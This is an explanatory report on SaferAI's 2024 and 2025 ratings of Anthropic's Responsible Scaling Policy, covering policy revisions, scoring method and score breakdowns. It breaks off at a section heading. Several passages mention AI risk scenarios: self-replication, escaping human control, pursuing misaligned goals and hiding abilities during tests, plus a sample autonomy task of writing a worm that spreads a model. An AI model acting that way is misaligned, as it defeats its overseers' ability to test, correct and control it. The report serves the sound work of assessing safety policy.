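# SaferAI's 2025 rating of Anthropic's safety policy

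## Anthropic's policy and SaferAI's first rating, 2023 to 2024

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates AI companies on how well they manage the risks of their models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, a score of 35%. No other company scored higher, but SaferAI still labelled the result "weak". The score applies to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic has revised the RSP several times, and the 35% is for version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). SaferAI first rated the company in October 2024, on a different scale, and within weeks objected to a rewrite of the policy.

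Anthropic issued the first RSP in September 2023. Eight months later, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed companies across the industry to publishing such a document. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, according to Longterm Wiki, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models before and during deployment, to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model beyond that point.

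These promises were voluntary, and companies had been slow to keep an earlier one. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four large developers had agreed to let the British government test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the government access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

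### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Under version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023), if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to have specified protections in place before training it further or letting anyone use it, and would pause if they were not ready. The policy covered only catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

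The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but don't raise the risk much, because they are too unreliable or add too little to what a search engine offers. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

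Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to secure its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, world-class experts would have to attack its defences, an exercise known as red teaming, and fail to extract seriously dangerous help.

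Anthropic also had to notice in time that a model was approaching the threshold, so it would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow only fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the dangerous level.

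Under the policy, if a model triggered a test, Anthropic could decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue, provided that it first updated the public document. It could also loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened disaster.

### The rating of October 2024

Version 1.0 was in force when SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported the results for *TIME* and interviewed Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder. Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments make such assessments themselves. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. Campos wanted AI companies to adopt principles that nuclear power, aviation and biosafety already share. SaferAI's main funders were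 Jaan Tallinn, an investor, and Founders Pledge, a nonprofit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed the ratings and said companies should not "grade their own homework".

SaferAI's researchers assessed each company's red teaming and its strategies for modelling threats and mitigating risk. They did not red-team any models themselves, and *TIME* corrected the first version of its story on this point. They scored six companies from 0 to 5, a scale that SaferAI replaced with percentages in 2025. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, and SaferAI rated it "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta, the French company Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI "very weak". xAI scored 0.

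Campos said xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped to raise the grade once it published more. A company with careful but secret procedures would presumably have scored no better. Anthropic's lead therefore depended heavily on its published policy, which it changed thirteen days later.

### Version 2.0 and SaferAI's objection

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October. It kept the central promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and reorganised the rest around "Capability Thresholds" and the "Required Safeguards" that each threshold triggers. SaferAI responded on 23 October with a critique titled "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards", and reportedly lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

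SaferAI complained that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions. Instead of the tests and measures in version 1.0, version 2.0 named the capabilities that Anthropic hoped to detect and the aims that its safeguards should achieve, and left the company to show later that it had met them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summed up the new approach as "trust us to handle it appropriately". He had expected the policy to grow more specific as the technology advanced, and he feared that looser wording would let Anthropic change its standards once competition intensified. His claim that the policy had become weaker and vaguer soon appeared in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum used by AI safety researchers.

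His main example was autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks in an appendix. Under version 2.0, as he presented it, the model had to be able either to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

The texts support him on the direction of the change. Version 1.0 described five tasks in detail, among them writing a simple worm that spreads a language model across undefended machines, and building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and ASL-3 applied if it passed half the tasks. In version 2.0 the nearest equivalent, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, is only a "checkpoint". On reaching it, Anthropic would test further, explain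 its plans and "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or come close, whereas under version 1.0 it had to stop training until safeguards were ready. The researcher threshold, which does carry an obligation, requires much greater capability.

However, the old threshold was less exact than SaferAI made it sound. Anthropic called the five tasks "placeholders" in the same appendix and expected them to change substantially. Careful readers disagreed about what the 50% referred to. One critic, who wrote *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, had accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold in its report on Claude 3 Opus, a model of early 2024, because the report treated success on the five tasks as only an early warning. After an exchange with an Anthropic employee, another participant reread the text and concluded that the threshold meant half of *all* tasks of that kind and difficulty,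 of which the five were a sample. The critic then withdrew the accusation. On that reading the test was also poor, because a model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and so of being judged below the threshold.

The policy still contained some numbers. Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of normal progress within one. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of more computing power (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements after training (3). Two years of growth at that rate is 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold. An outsider would struggle to use this figure because effective compute cannot be measured directly and has to be inferred from benchmark results.

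The weapons threshold, by contrast, became more specific. In 2023 Anthropic considered only whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Under version 2.0, the test is whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic science background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what that person could do in up to a year with the online resources of 2023. This test still requires judgement, and SaferAI's example does not include it.

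SaferAI's case is stronger on safeguards. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to keep records of ASL-3 use for at least 30 days and expected red teaming to take at least many dozens of expert hours per topic. In version 2.0, Anthropic refers to "any necessary retention" of logs and explicitly declines to set the number of red-teaming hours, the level of access or the criteria for passing. Anthropic also loosened the standard for success, from experts failing to extract dangerous help in 2023 to realistic attackers being "highly unlikely" to get it consistently in 2024.

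One of SaferAI's quotations doesn't support this point. The quoted line, about "mandatory external reviews" of security, comes from the ASL-2 list in version 1.0, and Anthropic carried it over unchanged into an appendix of version 2.0. For ASL-3, Anthropic added in version 2.0 that it expects independent validation of its threat modelling and regular testing by independent experts, which is more outside scrutiny than the old ASL-3 list contained.

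A commenter replying to SaferAI's claim in the LessWrong discussion reached a similarly mixed conclusion. The commenter wrote that the autonomy threshold and the deployment safeguards had become weaker, but that the weapons threshold and the security standard on the whole had not. The commenter also found the document vaguer, though the original had never been as precise as SaferAI implied.

### Anthropic's reasons

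Anthropic explained its reasons in a changelog and an announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, both published with the new version. The company had reviewed its first year under the policy and found small breaches. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks with tests it considered better, but had been unclear about where to record the change. Some evaluations had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

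In the changelog, Anthropic applied that lesson point by point. It argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Testing every three months had pushed staff to run evaluations frequently when they should have been improving them, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluation could not support such an exact figure. It also no longer believed that the autonomy abilities it had originally listed called for ASL-3 safeguards. It had chosen those abilities so that it would have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were.

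These are respectable reasons, and at least one critic later accepted them in part. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first criticized the new security standard as too vague to bind anyone. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic now stated exactly which attackers it meant to stop, from hacktivists to corporate spies, and which it did not. The critic then conceded that committing to particular measures too early would waste effort, since nobody yet knew which would work best, but maintained that a policy built on general aims needs strong outside auditors.

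SaferAI's worry about trust concerns the same condition. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took over at the same time, decide whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. If they decide to go ahead, they share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of the underlying reports and to commission an outside review about once a year, but that review would cover whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

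A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said this moved the "if" from test results to the personal judgement of two executives. Someone replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives' role was to accept or reject a case staff had already made. The commenter then retracted those two points but still thought the first version's conditions had been more objective.

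Anthropic employees took part in the LessWrong discussion, replying to the post's author rather than to SaferAI. One defended the lack of an outside audit by saying that no third party could yet do one and that Anthropic was funding new evaluators to change that. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had advised on version 1.0 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, agreed that METR was short of people. But the staff member said the larger obstacle was how much access and information AI companies were willing to give, and that Anthropic and others could do substantially more.

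## How SaferAI changed its method in 2025

The first rating did not directly assess who makes decisions about risk inside a company, although much of the criticism of version 2.0 concerned that. SaferAI had scored companies on how they identify risks, how they set and apply a limit on acceptable risk, and how they reduce risk. SaferAI explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of the method, that good governance improves performance in all three areas, so a separate mark might count it twice. It promised to address the problem in the next version.

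*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025) laid the groundwork for that version. It described what an AI developer would do if it managed risk the way the aviation and nuclear power industries do. Campos and colleagues found it striking that the companies' own safety frameworks hardly refer to the risk management literature.

### Four dimensions and a central idea

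Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four parts, which became the four dimensions of the 2025 rating. Risk identification covers known dangers from the research literature, open-ended red teaming to find unknown ones, and step-by-step scenarios of how each could lead to harm. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company states how much risk it will accept and turns that limit into measurements. Risk treatment covers safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by users and, for very capable models, positive evidence that the model is safe. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result. For example, a chief risk officer should advise on risky decisions but not make them.

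The central idea is risk tolerance, the most risk a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In American aviation, the regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI had no such regulator, so Campos and colleagues ask companies to choose and document their own figure.

In a fictional example, a company decides that the yearly risk of its AI model causing $500 million in economic damage must stay below 1%. To apply this limit to cyberattacks, the company needs a risk model, which breaks an attack into steps and estimates how much the AI would help with each. Experts might judge which hacking tasks an AI would have to master before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The AI's score on such tasks can then serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable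 sign of how dangerous the AI is.

In the example, the threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Once the AI reaches that score, the company must meet a threshold on a key control indicator, a measure of how well safeguards work. In this case, the threshold is level 3 on a scale of how hard the AI's weights are to steal. If the company can't meet it, it stops development until it can.

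Once a company fixes two of the three figures, the risk model determines the third. For example, to cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, a company would need either better security or a lower limit on the Cybench score. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so companies mostly have to limit what their models can do.

Anthropic's policy has a similar if-then structure but gives no figure for acceptable risk. In a report on Claude 3 Opus, quoted in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, Anthropic said only that its policy aims to bring risks "below acceptable levels". SaferAI argues that a company accepts some amount of risk whenever it picks a threshold, and that outsiders cannot dispute that amount if they never see it. It cites nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were poor, but making them led experts to publish their methods and improve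 them in response to criticism.

Still, nobody can yet calculate such figures reliably for AI. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below a set tolerance. A company might reasonably object that an invented number would look more precise than its knowledge justifies.

### From 65 criteria to one percentage

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explain how SaferAI turned this scheme into a rating. They divided the four dimensions into 65 criteria, each with a checklist, and applied them to twelve companies. For each of the 780 marks, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They later revised the paper, and its totals differ slightly from those of July 2025, with Anthropic at 34% instead of 35%.

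A company can receive one of seven marks on each criterion:

| Mark | What SaferAI sees in the safety framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of planning, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
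| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI wanted to distinguish a practice that is absent from one that a company barely mentions. A company earns less for saying it "may" do something than for saying it "will". For example, Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety arguments "will be updated" in certain ways, and in a later version that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's mark for monitoring safeguards. On some criteria, a company can make up for a weak promise by letting outside auditors check what it does.

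Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and SaferAI weights the criteria within it by how important it considers them. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, uses nearly the same criteria and shows how much one mark affects the total. On that sheet, Meta scored 90% for describing its risk tolerance in words and zero on two other criteria that require numbers. The three count equally, so Meta got 30% for defining a tolerance. The definition makes up 80% of the mark for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for how a company arrives at its limit, where Meta scored zero, so its mark for setting a tolerance was 24%. Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of the dimension, so Meta's 90% added only about two percentage points to its total.

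One SaferAI researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. All four were on the team that wrote the paper. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much they disagreed at first.

### Only promises count

The biggest change was that SaferAI considered only a company's safety framework in 2025. In 2024 it had considered everything the company published, including research papers and model cards (also called system cards), which describe a new model and its test results.

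Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A safety framework is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a paper or model card may record something a company did once. Some companies also publish far more than others, which could favour larger companies. And model cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that SaferAI could not assess them consistently.

The drawback is that a company gets no credit for good practice it has not promised to continue. Anthropic published work on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI could not tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment that had since ended. SaferAI replies that its criteria cover things companies ought to commit to publicly. Such promises may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI thinks safety frameworks exist to provide that kind of accountability.

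A company can earn full marks for a promise it breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes well. Anthropic's 35% therefore measures what the company has committed to do, and the rating contains no evidence on whether it does it.

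### Meta above Google DeepMind

The new method produced at least one surprising result, scoring Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave them 22% and 20% respectively in July 2025, and 21% and 20% in the revised paper. Other raters put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave it 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. Fortune (2025) reported that in the institute's next index, Google DeepMind was among the top three and Meta came sixth of eight.

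The difference lies largely in what each organisation measures. The Future of Life Institute asked six independent experts to judge companies on public material and anything else the companies chose to supply, and it also covered areas such as current harms and information sharing. When the panel graded safety frameworks alone, Meta and Google DeepMind both got a D+. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on the institute's detailed sheets, with 36% against 31% for risk analysis and evaluation and 33% against 17% in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). However, these sheets are weak as independent support for SaferAI because they follow its criteria so closely.

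SaferAI credits Meta with describing concrete scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent and with firmer plans for monitoring models after release. It faults Google DeepMind for discretionary wording, quoting "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta was already ahead in July 2025, before Google DeepMind issued the version containing that phrase, so the phrase cannot explain the original ranking. Siméon Campos told *TIME* in July that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies.

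Google DeepMind told *TIME* that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured" in the two organisations' reports. SaferAI's rating leaves out some of the company's safety efforts by design, so the 20% score is not a measure of how safe Google DeepMind is. But the company's response does not address Campos's complaint about commitments.

The lead is also very small. The criterion on describing risk tolerance in words, for example, carries about 2.3% of the total weight, so raising a company's mark on it from 25% to 50% adds about 0.6 points. Two such changes could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind in the revised paper, or of Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%).

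### Comparing 2024 with 2025

Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in October 2024, equivalent to 44%, and reportedly 1.9, or 38%, after version 2.0 of its policy. Its 35% in 2025 therefore looks like a further decline. News reports made similar comparisons. *TIME* wrote that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had lost ground, and both *TIME* and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta rose from 14% to 22%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) wrongly described the 2024 rating as "the same analysis".

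The arithmetic is right, but SaferAI changed the documents it read, its criteria and its scale at the same time. It told *TIME* that the more detailed method accounts for some of the differences. *TIME* also linked Anthropic's lower score to a change the company made to its policy shortly before releasing the Claude 4 models in May 2025. Nobody has shown how much of the drop comes from the new method and how much from the policy change.

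Some effects of the new method probably helped Anthropic. In the revised paper, Anthropic scores 49% on governance, which SaferAI did not rate separately in 2024. Its average on the other three dimensions is 29%, against 33% for OpenAI, so OpenAI would have come first without the governance dimension. The restriction to safety frameworks presumably lowered the scores of companies that publish a lot of research, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Given changes of this size, Anthropic's three-point drop from 38% is too small to interpret.

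xAI's rise from 0% to 18% is easier to interpret because it issued a draft safety framework in February 2025, between the two ratings. To compare Anthropic's scores fairly, SaferAI would have to rescore the 2024 policy under the 2025 criteria. SaferAI says it will keep the method fixed from now on, so that later scores can show whether a company's commitments have grown stronger or weaker.

### Limits and ties

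Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could disagree about the marks, such as whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Meta's results suggest how much this can matter. Meta got 90% for describing its risk tolerance in words on the Future of Life Institute's sheet of July 2025, but 75% in SaferAI's revised paper. Its mark for the whole dimension fell from 36% to 27%. SaferAI names only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their safety frameworks during its analysis, so a new text from Meta probably doesn't explain the drop. Stricter criteria may explain part of it, because the sheet's criterion was a tolerance for "most" risks and the paper's was a tolerance for all of them.

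SaferAI also checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model stays below it. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit even if the auditors it hires lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational. The benchmark compares a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods, and some of what it requires doesn't exist yet. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a process that could give strong assurance that a large language model is safe. No company could honestly have scored 100% at that time, so Anthropic's 35% does not mean that it did about a third of what was possible.

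SaferAI helped write the safety framework of one of the companies it rates, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and discloses this in a footnote. G42 came third of twelve in the revised paper with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It may have scored well because it took good advice or because its advisers knew what would score well, and readers can't tell which from the score.

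The link to Anthropic is weaker. Fabien Roger and five others wrote the February 2025 paper on which the criteria are based, and Roger also co-wrote a risk report for Anthropic. According to a note in the February paper, he worked on that paper while at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He did not co-write the paper that scores the companies.

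## Where Anthropic's 35% comes from

SaferAI published its new ratings on 17 July 2025. Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI scored 33%. TIME reported that no company did better than "weak", so that label covers scores up to at least 35%.

The detailed marks followed in December, when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) extended the rating to twelve companies. Anthropic still scored 35% in that first version. It scored 34% in the 2026 revision, where the median company scored 18%. The dimension scores below come from the revision. The last row gives the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company received on each criterion.

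| Company | July 2025 | Revised paper | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
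| Peer ceiling | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The total is the plain average of the four dimension scores, which is 34.25% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues don't explain why the figure fell by a point. A change in Anthropic's policy can't be the reason, because they rated version 2.2 throughout. The reason may be rounding. Calculating the total from the individual marks, without rounding the dimension scores first, gives about 34.5%, so a tiny change can make it round to 34% or 35%.

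### A lead of about one point

Anthropic trails OpenAI by six points on risk identification and by seven on risk analysis and evaluation. It leads by three on risk treatment and by fourteen on governance. The first two gaps lower Anthropic's total relative to OpenAI's by a little over three points, and the other two raise it by a little over four. Stelling and colleagues don't do this sum, but it follows from their table and explains why OpenAI would lead if governance didn't count.

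Governance has six parts with different weights:

| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic | Points this adds | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 10.9 | 28% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 | 48% |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 | 25% |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 | 45% |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 | 20% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 | 53% |
| Governance as a whole | 100% | 49% | 49 | 35% |

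Most of Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI comes from audit, culture and decision-making. OpenAI is ahead only on advice and challenge, because it has a standing Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and advises its leadership. Anthropic promises to ask for feedback but has no such group.

Before rounding, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about 1.1 points. Anthropic's promise about how often it tests its models is enough to account for that lead, because it adds 1.25 points to Anthropic's total and OpenAI scored zero on that criterion.

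Some of the marks are also open to dispute. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% both for letting outsiders replicate its capability tests and for letting them replicate its safeguard tests. Yet it notes in both cases that Anthropic only promises to publish material and ask experts for input, and doesn't commit to any replication. OpenAI got 25% on both criteria. If Anthropic had got the same, its lead over OpenAI would have been half as large.

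OpenAI's advantage on risk identification is recent. Anthropic scored 28% on this dimension and OpenAI 27% on the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 score sheet, which used nearly identical criteria. OpenAI's score has since risen from 50% to 75% for covering known risks, and from 10% to 50% for explaining which risks it leaves out. SaferAI doesn't list OpenAI among the companies that changed their frameworks during its analysis, so the graders probably changed their minds.

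### Anthropic's highest marks

SaferAI gave Anthropic 100% for the frequency of its tests, the only 100% it gave any company on any criterion. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tests a model thoroughly once the model's effective compute has grown fourfold or six months of improvements after training have accumulated. SaferAI found no other company that sets both a time interval and an amount of computing power. The mark doesn't measure how strict the schedule is. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, and got 90%. Anthropic's interval was also three months before version 2.0.

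SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for testing its models as hard as an attacker would. Anthropic assumes that someone may steal a model or break through its safeguards, so it tests versions without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. It also considers what attackers could gain from extra tools, expert prompting and further training. SaferAI wanted figures, such as how much computing power Anthropic uses for that further training.

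Anthropic scored 90% on protection for staff who speak up. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises rules that protect them from retaliation and let complaints about the officer reach the board. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, a commitment SaferAI found nowhere else. OpenAI scored 25% because it has a whistleblower policy but makes no promise against retaliation.

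SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave no other company more than 25% for a similar role. SaferAI's criteria require the role to be purely advisory, and it considers the policy unclear on whether the officer also makes decisions. But in the passages SaferAI quotes, the officer approves training and deployment decisions, so the role is not purely advisory. A stricter grader could have given a lower score.

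SaferAI also gave Anthropic 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust because Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside its board. However, the passages SaferAI quotes only entitle the Trust to be consulted and informed, not to block a model.

SaferAI again gives Anthropic 75% for its yearly outside reviews. It objects that they cover only procedure, and that Anthropic doesn't specify how much access the reviewers will have. G42 got 90% for promising annual audits, although those audits too check compliance with its framework. SaferAI also credits G42 with seeking expert advice on its assessments, but Anthropic makes a similar promise.

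SaferAI gives Anthropic partial credit under six criteria in three dimensions for its passage about independent checks in ASL-3 security audits. The criteria include validation of risk models (50%) and internal audit (25%). SaferAI objects that "we expect" is weak language and that the checks concern only security.

### Anthropic's lowest marks

Anthropic scored 0% on the search for unknown risks, which makes up 5% of the overall rating. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests for the dangers on its list, mainly weapons of mass destruction and AI that does AI research on its own, but it has not promised to look for others. SaferAI suggests that Anthropic commit to open-ended red teaming by its own staff and by outsiders, and describe their methods, resources and expertise.

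Anthropic also got 0% for looking for new dangers after release. It promises to make "a compelling case" that it hasn't overlooked any major threat, but SaferAI objects that Anthropic would base this case on prior reasoning rather than on what happens once people use the model.

For known risks, Anthropic got 50% for coverage and 25% for explaining what it leaves out. It gives cyberattacks a lower priority because AI may help defenders too, and it excludes highly persuasive AI because it doesn't yet understand the danger well enough. SaferAI argues that a poorly understood risk should be studied rather than dismissed. It also faults Anthropic for not explaining why it leaves out loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. That criticism is somewhat harsh, because the policy requires Anthropic to deal with "models pursuing misaligned goals" once a model can replace an entry-level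 researcher. SaferAI gives some credit for this under risk treatment.

Anthropic scored 7% on risk tolerance, which earned it about 0.6 of the 8.75 points available toward the total. It never defines its "acceptable levels" of risk. SaferAI gave it 25% for describing a tolerance in words, since its capability thresholds imply one, but 0% on two criteria that require probabilities and 0% for how it sets its limit. SaferAI wants Anthropic to state a limit for each type of risk, separately from the capability thresholds, and to let regulators or the public contribute.

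Without such a limit, Anthropic can't show that its safeguards keep risk low enough, and SaferAI gave it only 10% for connecting its safeguards to a limit. SaferAI also thinks the limit should not depend on what competitors do, so it objects to a footnote in which Anthropic reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous threshold without similar protection. Anthropic reasons that its own model would add little to the danger in that situation, and it promises that it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

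Anthropic's policy describes its ASL-2 safeguards in more detail than the ASL-3 safeguards that already applied to its latest models. An appendix lists ASL-2 security measures in six categories, but for ASL-3 the policy mostly describes the results Anthropic wants and gives examples. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for defining its security measures and 50% for defining its safeguards against misuse, and asked it to name the actual ASL-3 measures. Amazon published nearly three pages on its defences, down to the encryption standards, despite the possible objection that this helps attackers, and got 90% for security.

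Anthropic scored 14% for safeguards against loss of control. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. SaferAI gave 25% for this plan and 10% each for the evidence and the assumptions behind it. The printed weights would make the score 16% rather than 14%, but the difference changes Anthropic's total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

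SaferAI asks Anthropic to set technical milestones and estimate when it must reach them. It also suggests testing the methods on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. It wants Anthropic to state its assumptions, for instance that a model isn't hiding its abilities during tests or that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer. Scores here were low for every company, with a high of 30% for OpenAI and a median of 6%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that effective methods remain an open research problem.

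In governance, Anthropic got 0% for a management risk committee and 0% for a central team that coordinates all work on risk. SaferAI's only explanation for either mark is that it found no relevant passage. Most companies have the same gaps. Only G42 has a formal management risk committee, and no company got more than 50% for a central team. Anthropic's board has no risk committee either, but SaferAI gave it 25% because it approves the policy and receives the main reports. OpenAI and Naver, whose boards have risk committees, got 90%.

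### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling is 54%, compared with Anthropic's 35%. The ceiling was 52% in the first version of the paper and 53% on SaferAI's ratings site, according to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*

Anthropic scores highest on governance, at 49%, but this is also the dimension where it is furthest below the ceiling, which is 75%. It could close part of that gap by adding three bodies that other companies have already written into their frameworks: a management risk committee like G42's, and a board committee and an advisory group like OpenAI's. Matching those companies' marks for these bodies would add nearly four points to Anthropic's total.

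Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had bodies of this kind, so Stelling and colleagues suspect that AI companies could adopt them but haven't. In risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is only 39%, they think the necessary methods may not exist yet. Even if Anthropic copied the best of every competitor, it would still have no numerical risk tolerance.

The ceiling shows that, for each criterion, some company has promised that standard in writing. It doesn't show that the company keeps its promise, or that one company could keep all the promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but recognise that a company further from the frontier may promise more because it faces less pressure to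 act on its promises.

The 54% is also lower than what a company could promise, because SaferAI counts only current frameworks. OpenAI promised in its first framework to make a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk as they emerged, but later dropped that promise. The ceiling for unknown risks is therefore only 10%, much less than OpenAI once committed to.

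## The policy changes SaferAI criticised, and Anthropic's answers

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The change concerned employees who might steal a model's weights. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. SaferAI and TIME both cited the change to explain Anthropic's lower score, but they describe it differently, and neither description quite matches the policy.

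### The footnote on insiders

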